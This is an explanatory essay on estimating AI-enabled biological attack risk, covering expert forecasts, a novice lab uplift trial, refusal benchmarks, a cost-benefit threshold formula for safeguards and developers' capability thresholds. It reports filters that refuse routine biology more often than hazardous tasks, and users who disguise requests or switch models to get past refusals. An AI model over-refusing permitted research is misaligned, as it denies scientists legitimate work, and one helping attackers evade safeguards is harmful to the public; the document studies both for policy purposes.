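A new kind of evidence appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed five cases in which users concealed their countries while seeking Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. The estimate of how many people would attempt an attack is among the weakest parts of Righetti's model, so records like these could eventually be valuable. However, the five cases were not attempted attacks, and Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing a *New York Times* analysis, reports that the requests appeared to come from state laboratories, which Righetti's model leaves out.

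Forecasters can still be tested on questions that can be answered sooner. In the July 2025 survey, the Institute asked experts when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the virology test, which covers problems that arise in experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The Institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio checked and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. By the winter of 2025–26, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all outperforming human experts on the test.

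This mistake should have changed the experts' estimate of the risk. They had put it at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. One person can hold both estimates only if she thinks the chance of a match is 20% or less, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once she learns that AI has matched the virologists, her estimate should be 1.5%.

Yet the 77 people whom Parry and colleagues surveyed after that result was public still gave a median estimate of 0.3%. They were a different sample, and some may not have known about the result. People who imagine AI passing a test may also picture a more dangerous world than the one that exists when it does. If so, forecasts such as "the risk would be 1.5% if AI could do this" are a poor guide to what the same experts would say once AI could.

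### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work, which test scores don't show. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on a series of harmless tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. Each person was randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

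The main outcome was finishing three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), as did 4 of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%).

So few people succeeded that the size of any effect cannot be estimated precisely from this result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they found, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

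Other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after low success rates made the planned one uninformative, so it deserves less weight.

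Participants who had AI lost some confidence in it over the eight weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial's conditions differed from a real attempt in both directions. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and simplified some of the tasks, which made success easier. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, could not work on the tasks outside the sessions, and had eight weeks in total. Righetti's first test for AI is a longer trial with a complete procedure, so nobody should put the 5.2% or the 6.6% straight into his table. (He was also a senior author of the trial.)

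More importantly, the models date from mid-2025 and are now out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that current AI could do. By early October 2026, nobody seemed to have published a laboratory trial of novices using newer models.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the tests done without a laboratory, in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the developer's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The developer concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but concedes that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Those are reasons to doubt any conclusion from the test, including a reassuring one.

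AI clearly helps with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who answered biology questions or completed programming tasks. Scale Labs, which took part in the research, reports that novices with AI consistently beat those with only internet search, and did better than trained experts on several tests. The most likely explanation for the contrast with the laboratory trial is that hands-on laboratory work is a separate skill, which AI in 2025 was not good at teaching. But the two studies also used different people and tasks.

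### Who predicted the trial best

The Institute used the trial to compare forecasters. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would finish the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
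| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |

The superforecasters did best, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, but the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, much as the practitioners in the medical surveys overestimated the probability of common diseases that they treat every week. This explanation is a guess, and one trial is limited evidence of how well each group forecasts.

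In the two checks, the experts erred in opposite directions. AI passed the virology test at least five years before most of them expected, but they overestimated how much practical help it would give novices. If forecasters always erred in the same direction, an official could adjust for it, as the doctor did with the calculator that doubled every risk. Here she wouldn't know whether to raise the estimates or lower them.

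The people who best predicted the trial's result gave only slightly lower estimates of the overall risk, which could not be checked. The median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18% among the 15 best predictors, compared with 0.3% among everyone. Those 15 still disagreed widely, with a quarter of them at 0.01% or less and a quarter at about 0.7% or more.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked them about the outbreak again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the median for the 15 best predictors fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

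That is a small change for people who had expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate. It may be reasonable, because someone whose 0.3% estimate mainly reflected the risk from accidents, states or skilled biologists had little reason to revise it when novices failed. The newer models of 2028 might also do better. But an estimate based mostly on dread would have changed little too, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

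The forecasters also agreed more closely the second time. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence builds consensus. Evidence must explain some of the closer agreement, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and people tend to move towards the group's view whether or not it is right.

The forecasters' median probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they were asked to suppose that 25% of novices in a future trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it. It rose to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded with AI. These answers are useful because the forecasters gave them in advance, so anyone who later sees such a result and wants to keep the old estimate will have to explain why. The forecasters themselves expected lower success rates with AI. Their median prediction was 7% for a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% for 2030.

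### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable to use

The best-known case against such estimates is a 2024 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The essay is about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, but much of its argument also applies to epidemics.

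They argue that a probability can rest on past cases, as an insurer's does, or on a tested theory, as an astronomer's does when she calculates whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. An estimate of existential risk from AI has neither basis, only personal judgement, and they see no reason for a government to restrict people's freedom because of a number that others can reasonably reject.

They also say that a good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because the usual questions don't test whether someone can tell a small probability from a very small one. Under the Brier score, if the true probability is 0.3%, a forecaster who says 1.5% expects a penalty only 0.00014 higher than one who says 0.3%. Saying 45% when the true probability is 60% brings an expected added penalty over 150 times as large, so a forecaster could overstate every rare danger fivefold and still rank among the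 best.

For biological attacks, part of this argument is weaker than it is for extinction. Some steps in Righetti's model concern things that people can count or measure, although the model is not a tested theory. There are records of how many people have biology degrees and how deadly past epidemics were, and trials can measure how much AI helps a novice. Righetti accepts that the evidence is poor on how many people would attempt an attack and whether a release would spread. Because the model multiplies the steps together, a tenfold error in either of these makes the final probability wrong by a factor of ten, however well researchers measure the rest.

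Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether to count failed and suspected uses of biological weapons as past cases. Most counted only events that met the question's definition. They started from a rate of zero, because no non-state group is even suspected of having killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon. The true probability must be above zero, but past cases aren't enough to estimate how far above.

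*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the underlying research to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. Hong and colleagues have since addressed some of these problems with a trial in a real laboratory, whose plan they published in advance. Most of the people who had predicted the trial's result were wrong.

Defenders of these estimates usually argue that governments and companies have to decide anyway. Righetti argues that a simple model at least shows which assumption two people disagree about. Leaving the probability unstated also causes problems, as it did in 1976, when officials had no number to lower after the swine flu virus failed to spread.

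This is a good reply to someone who wants no numbers at all, but Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of risks, which is close to break-even analysis. Their objection applies most strongly when someone takes a single figure, such as 0.3% or 1%, from a survey and compares it with a threshold as if it came from a calibrated risk equation.

Experts had not settled the matter by the autumn of 2026. Enikos quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, who thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on the risk but that models designed for biology could change that. According to the commentary in War on the Rocks, some people exaggerate the risk while others are complacent about it. AI will probably make some design work easier, the commentary argues, but an attacker will still need specialist supplies.

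How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Three-quarters of the Institute's 77 forecasters put the annual probability at 1% or less, so most of them would reject a measure that was worthwhile only if the probability was above 5%. If a measure was worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, some forecasters would support it and others would oppose it, and no evidence available in 2026 could show whose estimate was right.

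## Calculating an action threshold for AI safeguards

An analyst can calculate the threshold for a safeguard from its cost, the share of attacks it would prevent and the harm an attack would do. She can do this even though the forecasters disagree about the probability of an attack.

### Matching the parts

| Medicine | AI biosecurity |
|---|---|
| Patient | A model, together with everybody who can use it |
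| Disease | The model adds materially to the chance of an attack |
| Treatment | A safeguard, such as a filter, vetted access or a delayed release |
| Test | A capability evaluation or an uplift trial |
| Harm of needless treatment | Blocked research, delay and expense |

The disease has no simple counterpart in AI. A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, but a model could add one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack, or one in a hundred, and "materially" doesn't specify how much is enough. The blood-clot version of the threshold avoids this problem because it uses the probability of an event without treatment. For AI, the event is an attack that would happen this year if the model had no safeguard, but would not happen if the model didn't exist. Its probability is the model's added annual probability, p.

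In this scheme, a filter is a treatment for the model as a whole, but it also works like a diagnostic test on each request, with false positives and false negatives. The false negatives reduce the number of attacks it prevents, and the false positives account for much of its downside.

### The formula

Call the safeguard's yearly cost C, the share of the model's added attacks that it prevents e, and the loss from one attack L. In a year when no attack was coming, the safeguard costs C and achieves nothing, so H = C. In a year when one was coming, it saves eL on average and still costs C, so B = eL − C. The ordinary treatment threshold then becomes

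p* = H / (H + B) = C / (C + eL − C) = C / (eL)

This threshold is also the break-even probability, because the expected saving, p × eL, equals C at that point. If C is larger than eL, the threshold is above 100%, and the safeguard is not worth having even if an attack is certain.

All the inputs must refer to the same attacks. Suppose a model raises the annual probability of an attack from 0.15% to 0.2%, and a safeguard would remove the whole increase. The safeguard's expected annual benefit is 0.05% of L. Multiplying L by the total of 0.2% would give a benefit four times its actual size.

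### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a hypothetical safeguard costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of the added attacks. Righetti equates an extra 0.85 percentage points of annual probability with about $100 billion a year in deaths, which implies a loss (L) of about $12 trillion per attack. The threshold is $1 billion divided by half of $12 trillion, or 1 in 6,000.

Righetti's estimate of the added probability, 0.85%, is about 50 times the threshold. It assumes no new safeguards, as the formula requires. If he is right, this safeguard would prevent about $50 billion of expected harm a year for $1 billion.

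The 77 forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues would not all want the safeguard. Their median estimate for the probability of any human-caused epidemic was 0.3% a year. Someone who accepts that figure should want the safeguard if she attributes at least 6% of the risk to the model. But a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or less, and they should reject the safeguard even if they attribute the entire risk to AI.

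The next table changes the inputs by a factor of ten, except that e can't rise above 100%.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6,000 |
| Cost of $100 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| Cost of $10 billion | 1 in 600 |
| Loss of $1.2 trillion | 1 in 600 |
| Loss of $120 trillion | 1 in 60,000 |
| Prevents 5% of attacks | 1 in 600 |
| Prevents all attacks | 1 in 12,000 |
| High cost, low loss, prevents 5% | 1 in 6 |
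| Low cost, high loss, prevents all | 1 in 1.2 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 200,000. With the unfavourable inputs, the safeguard would be worthwhile only if an attack was more likely than not within four years, whereas with the favourable inputs almost anyone who takes the risk seriously should want it.

### Why each safeguard has its own threshold

The costs and effects below are also invented, and L is still $12 trillion. Under vetted access, the public gets a version of the model with most biology blocked, while approved scientists get a fuller one. The third option delays the release by three months and then uses vetted access. For this option, attacks are assumed to be equally likely throughout the year.

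| Measure | Cost in the first year | Attacks prevented | Threshold, compared with doing nothing | Threshold, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | $50 million | 30% | 1 in 72,000 | – |
| Vetted access | $1 billion | 50% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Delay, then vetted access | $10.75 billion | 62.5% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 150 |

The last column matters more than the one before it. If an official puts p at 1 in 4,000, vetted access yields a net gain of $500 million a year over doing nothing. But the narrow filter yields $850 million, so she should choose the filter. An agency that compared every measure only with doing nothing would approve measures that were too strict.

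Delay does poorly in this example partly because it has no lasting effect. It would be worth more if the developer used the three months to build a better filter. Anthropic faced roughly this choice with its Fable 5 model in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for everyone by "weeks or months". It accepted the false positives because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". This reason concerns L, and the announcement gives no accompanying probability.

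These thresholds also show when a test is worth running. Suppose a developer would estimate the added probability at 0.05% if an uplift trial found that the model gave novices no help, and at 0.85% if it found that the model helped them a lot. Both estimates are above the threshold for vetted access, 1 in 2,500 (0.04%), so the trial can't change that decision. It could change the decision to delay, because the threshold for delay, 1 in 150 (0.67%), is between the two estimates.

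But the trial has its own cost, which is T in the medical formula. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift trials as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks. If the developer holds back the model during a trial of that length, the trial itself would cause most of a three-month delay and, at the rate in the table, cost about $6 billion.

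Other defences also reduce the expected benefit of the safeguard. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises a RAND report with nine measures, including public health preparedness. If better preparation halved the loss from an attack, the threshold in the main example would double to 1 in 3,000. RAND also sees preparedness as a deterrent, and to the extent that it deters attackers, it lowers p rather than raising the threshold.

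### What safeguards cost

Nobody has a reliable figure for C. The best recent evidence concerns how often safeguards block legitimate work, which is only one ingredient.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. It tested 16 combinations of ten models and various software set-ups. The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. The refusal rate was nearly always higher for the routine tasks.

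As a diagnostic test, that is worse than useless, since a positive result lowers the probability of a hazard. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them. Most refusals came from filters the companies run outside the model, which seemed to react to the wording of a request. Set-ups that caught more hazards also refused more routine work (correlation 0.91). So the companies seem mostly to have chosen how strict to be, and to have made less progress in distinguishing hazardous tasks from routine ones.

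Even when a model refuses few hazardous tasks, e can be higher than the refusal rate. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a harmful project would probably take many exchanges with a model. If a filter caught only 10% of dangerous requests and an attacker needed to make 20, the filter would have an 88% chance of flagging at least one, assuming each request's chance of being caught was independent. The flag helps only if somebody acts on it. If the attacker can simply rephrase the request, e could be close to zero.

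*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design questions in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. It also scored how well each model separated risky questions from harmless ones, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without detecting more of the risky questions. That kind of change raises C without improving e. "Risky" here only means that a question involved a toxin or a dangerous organism, and many people ask such questions because they are working on treatments.

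Averages over all users can hide how often biologists are blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said at the launch that the model's safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the filter blocked every one, that figure would still be correct. In August Anthropic retrained the filter and reported about 85% fewer biology-related blocks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers gained much less from the change than patients and students did.

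Users had complained loudly in the meantime. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected examples, including one in which the filter had blocked a physician's question about unsolved problems in cancer research. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reported that some sessions stopped halfway through a task. These complaints show that the errors happened, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people don't post screenshots of ordinary answers.

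When Fable 5's filter blocks a question, an older model answers it, so the user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers. That difference is close to nothing for a school question but may be large for research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives some idea of what an unvetted biologist loses. It reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser restrictions for vetted users, designed proteins for 12 targets and that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. This is Anthropic's own measurement, though outside laboratories tested the designs.

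Sometimes the older model refuses as well. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small comparison that two researchers ran in September. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples. All the open-weight models they tried answered it, one of them for five cents, and two scored higher than Opus 5. The comparison used only one question, marked by the person who wrote it, but it shows how C and e are connected, since a refused attacker can use the same substitute as a refused scientist. If free substitutes cut both C and e to a tenth, the threshold would not change, but the safeguard would achieve only a tenth as much.

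Vetting spares approved scientists most false positives, but they have to do paperwork. For its biology model GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI requires research with a clear public benefit, controls against abuse, and a secure environment limited to approved users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. A large drug company can meet those conditions more easily than a small university laboratory.

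Some measures put costs on other industries. Proposals published by the Belfer Center would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen every order above a minimum length and to verify every customer. Good public estimates of the cost are hard to find.

Even if C has not been measured, an official can compare $1 billion a year with specific losses. C would reach that amount if 100,000 biologists each lost two hours a week, with an hour of their time valued at $100. It would also reach $1 billion if overcautious filters slowed medical research enough to cause about 114 deaths a year, at the $8.75 million per death that Righetti's report uses. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues, without giving numbers, that such restrictions could hold back new therapies for decades. This argument is speculative, but so is the case for most values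 of p, and an analyst who counts the deaths that safeguards might prevent should also count those they might cause.

### Attackers adapt

An attacker can switch to another model in a minute, whereas bacteria take years to evolve resistance to an antibiotic. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which someone exploits the differences between models' refusals. Attackers can also disguise what they are doing. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users in Anthropic's five cases tried to hide their countries and the purpose of their research.

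One developer's e depends on what the others do, because attackers can switch to another developer's model. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models, and a safeguard would cost each of them $100 million a year. If only one developer adopts the safeguard, it prevents 1% of attacks. It prevents 10% if nine adopt it and 50% if all ten do.

| Who is deciding | Extra cost | Extra attacks prevented | Threshold |
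|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, acting alone | $100 million | 1% | 1 in 1,200 |
| All ten together | $1 billion | 50% | 1 in 6,000 |
| The tenth, after nine have acted | $100 million | 40% | 1 in 48,000 |

If the added probability is 1 in 3,000, the ten developers should act together, but none should act first. The last to act would contribute by far the most, and in practice that may be the developer of an open-weight model, who can't add the safeguard after release.

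These complications make the threshold harder to calculate, but forecasting can still be kept separate from the decision. The analyst has to forecast how attackers would behave under each combination of safeguards, so she supplies e as well as p. Both are still forecasts, and the severity of a possible epidemic is no reason to adjust them.

### One decision covers everybody

A doctor who treats 1,000 patients, each at a 10% risk, can expect to see about 100 of them benefit. A government that requires a safeguard against an attack with a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening each year will probably never see a benefit. If it keeps the safeguard for 50 years at $1 billion a year, there is a 98% chance that no attack would have happened even without it. A badly wrong estimate of p also affects every user of the model at once, whereas misjudging one patient's risk doesn't affect the other 999.

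Expected utility theory applies to single choices as well as repeated ones, so the umbrella is worth carrying above a 9% chance of rain even for someone who goes out only once. But gains and losses can be expected to even out only over many choices, and officials who can't rely on that may reasonably want to be more cautious than the average implies. They can do so openly by giving a catastrophic loss more weight. If they consider one loss of $12 trillion three times as bad as 12,000 separate losses of $1 billion, the threshold falls from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 18,000. The probability estimate doesn't change, so it remains separate from the decision.

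Developers can also sort questions by risk and set a separate threshold for each group, much as the malaria study gave adults and children different advice. Marshall and colleagues divide their 542 test questions into three groups. Models should refuse to answer 249 of them, on a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, for general users. They should answer 149 only for vetted scientists and 144 for anyone.

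### The people who pay are not the ones who decide

A patient who takes a blood thinner accepts a risk of bleeding to lower her own risk of a clot, and she can refuse the drug. But nobody asked biologists whether they would give up some of their tools to lower everyone's risk of an epidemic, or asked the public whether it would accept a higher risk for faster research.

Access restrictions also affect some scientists more than others. Access to Mythos 5.1 began with a set of American organisations. GPT-Rosalind was open only to American companies at first, and eligible organisations elsewhere could apply from September, five months later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, argues that broad restrictions do the most harm to researchers in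 countries such as Brazil, where laboratory supplies and software are already harder to get.

A developer acting in its own interest would use a different threshold. Suppose a company would pay the whole $1 billion cost of a safeguard but could lose at most $100 billion after an attack, because that is all the company is worth. Its threshold would be $1 billion divided by half of $100 billion, or 2%, which is 120 times the threshold for society as a whole, so it would restrict too little. If the company instead took full account of the harm from an attack but paid only $50 million of the cost, with researchers bearing the rest, its threshold would be 1 in 120,000, and it would restrict far too much.

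The formula's answer therefore depends on whose losses are counted. This is a serious problem for calculating the correct threshold, but it does not affect the estimate of p. If anything, it strengthens the case for keeping the probability apart from the decision, because people with opposed interests need at least one number that none of them has adjusted.

### The loss and the share prevented are guesses too

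Researchers can usually measure how much good a medical treatment does, but for AI safeguards, L and e are about as uncertain as p. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. At $8.75 million per death, that range puts L between about $0.9 trillion and $88 trillion. The uncertainty in L alone means the threshold in the main example could be anywhere from 1 in 440 to 1 in 44,000.

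Even the central figure depends on how one calculates it. Valuing the 2.5 million deaths directly gives about $22 trillion, not $12 trillion, because the middle results of Righetti's simulation don't multiply together exactly. The web summary of his report values an extra 0.5 percentage points at $120 billion a year, which implies $24 trillion. All of these figures include only deaths and leave out the economic damage to survivors.

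An analyst with several possible values of L should average the losses, not the thresholds. If L is equally likely to be $1.2 trillion or $120 trillion, the average is $60.6 trillion and the threshold is about 1 in 30,000. Averaging the thresholds for each loss, 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000, would give about 1 in 1,200, which is about 25 times too high.

This rules out one version of the separation, in which experts report only a probability and officials supply everything else. Officials know no more about how deadly an epidemic would be, or how well a filter works, than about how likely an attack is, so they would need experts for all three estimates. Officials would still decide how much weight to give a death, how much to give research, and how cautious to be.

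### Worse attacks may also be likelier

The medical formula assumes that benefits and harms don't depend on the probability. With AI they may well depend on it, because a more capable model could make attacks easier and deadlier. Righetti estimates that an AI that coached people in laboratory work and planning would bring expected deaths to 14,000 a year, and that the figure would be 50,000 if the AI could also help discover new viruses.

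Suppose an analyst can't tell which of two equally likely descriptions fits a new model:

| | Added annual probability | Loss from an attack | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 0.1% | $12 trillion | $12 billion |
| More capable | 1% | $48 trillion | $480 billion |

The average expected loss is $246 billion a year. If she reported only the average probability, 0.55%, and someone else multiplied it by the average loss, $30 trillion, the result would be $165 billion, a third too low. Both averages are correct, but multiplying them ignores that the high probability and the high loss occur together.

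A similar mistake can make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose nine attacks in ten would be crude and cost $2 trillion each, while the tenth would be by an expert and cost $102 trillion. The average is $12 trillion, as before. A filter that stops five of the nine crude attacks, but never the expert, prevents half of all attacks but only 8% of the harm. Its threshold is 1 in 1,000, not the 1 in 6,000 we would get by using the share of attacks prevented. So e should be the share of the expected loss that a safeguard prevents.

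The basic formula has a single p and a single L, so it can't cover several kinds of attack. The analyst would have to list each kind with its own probability, loss and value of e, and officials would add up the results before comparing the total with C. A single probability of attack would therefore not be enough to decide on a safeguard, even if forecasters could agree on one. The analyst can still fill in each row without regard to what officials will do with it, but she can no longer leave severity to them.

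## How AI developers and regulators set their thresholds

AI developers mostly decide on safeguards by testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold, rather than by comparing a probability with a break-even figure. This practice spread after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". According to Koessler and colleagues, the companies could define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or in other ways.

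A capability threshold, like a laboratory's cut-off for an abnormal reading, specifies neither how likely harm is nor how likely it must be to justify acting. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the threshold still reflects some tolerance for risk, but makes it less explicit than a stated limit would.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High but conceded in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

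ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions, although all the models beat the average human score. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than the other models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, and the model answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but also found mistakes that could set a less experienced person back by months.

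OpenAI said it gave the rating because its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and a series of small improvements could cross it even if no single one did. This is a sensible concern about capability, but it doesn't address how many people would misuse the model or how often they would succeed. OpenAI gave no probability of harm when it explained the decision.

The rating led to restrictions on the model. Fortune (2025) reported that it would refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and that other systems would flag suspicious requests for experts to review. One member of OpenAI's staff said he couldn't be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI later gave an almost identically worded explanation for a version of GPT-5.

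### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-2 model as one that could replace the rare experts such a project would need.

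| Model | What the developer concluded | What it did | Probability of harm attached to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | Refusals and expert review of flagged requests | None |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-1 but not CB-2, "a much less clear judgment" than before | Blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5 | None |
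| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Kept Fable 5's biological safeguards, with looser ones for vetted users | None |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026, and Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | Both treated as CB-1 | Used the same biological protections for both | None |

The June judgement was close. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but placed it below CB-2. Outsiders can't easily check judgements like this. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. It knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than one Anthropic had introduced in May.

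Anthropic sometimes describes the level of risk in words. *Section 1*, from notes on the card for an earlier model called Mythos Preview, reports that the company rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low" with its safeguards in place. That phrase could mean one chance in 1,000 or one in a million. *Section 2* of the same notes describes a February 2026 change in Anthropic's policy that put less weight on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The change brings the company closer to estimating risk, though it has not yet stated a number.

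When a threshold isn't tied to a probability, readers can't easily tell whether a change to it also changes how much risk the developer accepts. CB-2 used to cover models that could help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In a later version, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording looks harder to meet, but it may only express what Anthropic always meant. If Anthropic had tied the original threshold to a probability, such as an extra one in 10,000 chance of an attack each year, readers could ask whether that figure had changed.

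### A low threshold or a default rule

Suppose two companies have each built a model like ChatGPT agent. The first thinks releasing it without safeguards would add 1 in 5,000 to the annual chance of an attack, and its action threshold is 1 in 20,000. The second has never considered the probability and adds safeguards unless tests show that a model can't help a novice. Both companies add the same safeguards and could truthfully say they lacked definitive evidence and chose to be cautious.

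Researchers have the same trouble when they infer a doctor's threshold from her prescriptions. An outsider would have to see the companies in other situations to tell them apart. If the safeguards became ten times as expensive, the first company's threshold would rise to 1 in 2,000 and it would drop them, while the second would keep them. If a trial showed that novices got no help from the model, the second company would drop the safeguards, but the first might keep them because skilled biologists could still misuse the model. No case in the table provides either test.

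Other possible explanations are that a company privately thinks an attack is fairly likely, or that it mainly wants to protect its reputation.

Anthropic does not seem to follow a single default rule when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, the level of its policy that calls for stricter safeguards, so it applied them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In 2026 it was unsure whether its models had reached CB-2 but treated them as below that threshold. Perhaps it was less unsure the second time, or perhaps it wants stronger evidence before declaring the higher level. Publishing a probability that Mythos 5 met the CB-2 definition, such as 10% or 40%, would have helped readers judge which explanation was right.

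NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, and recommends this kind of precaution to other developers. Koessler and colleagues are more critical of how companies set such thresholds. They observe that companies mostly consider whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and give less attention to how likely that is. The resulting thresholds can be too strict, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences. NTI's argument would support an expensive safeguard as strongly as a cheap one, so it can't show how much precaution is enough.

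### Using a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator or company first set a risk threshold, such as the largest increase it will accept in the probability of an epidemic of a given size. Analysts would then model the steps from an AI capability to a death, and use that model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without extra safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and the developer would test its AI models against it.

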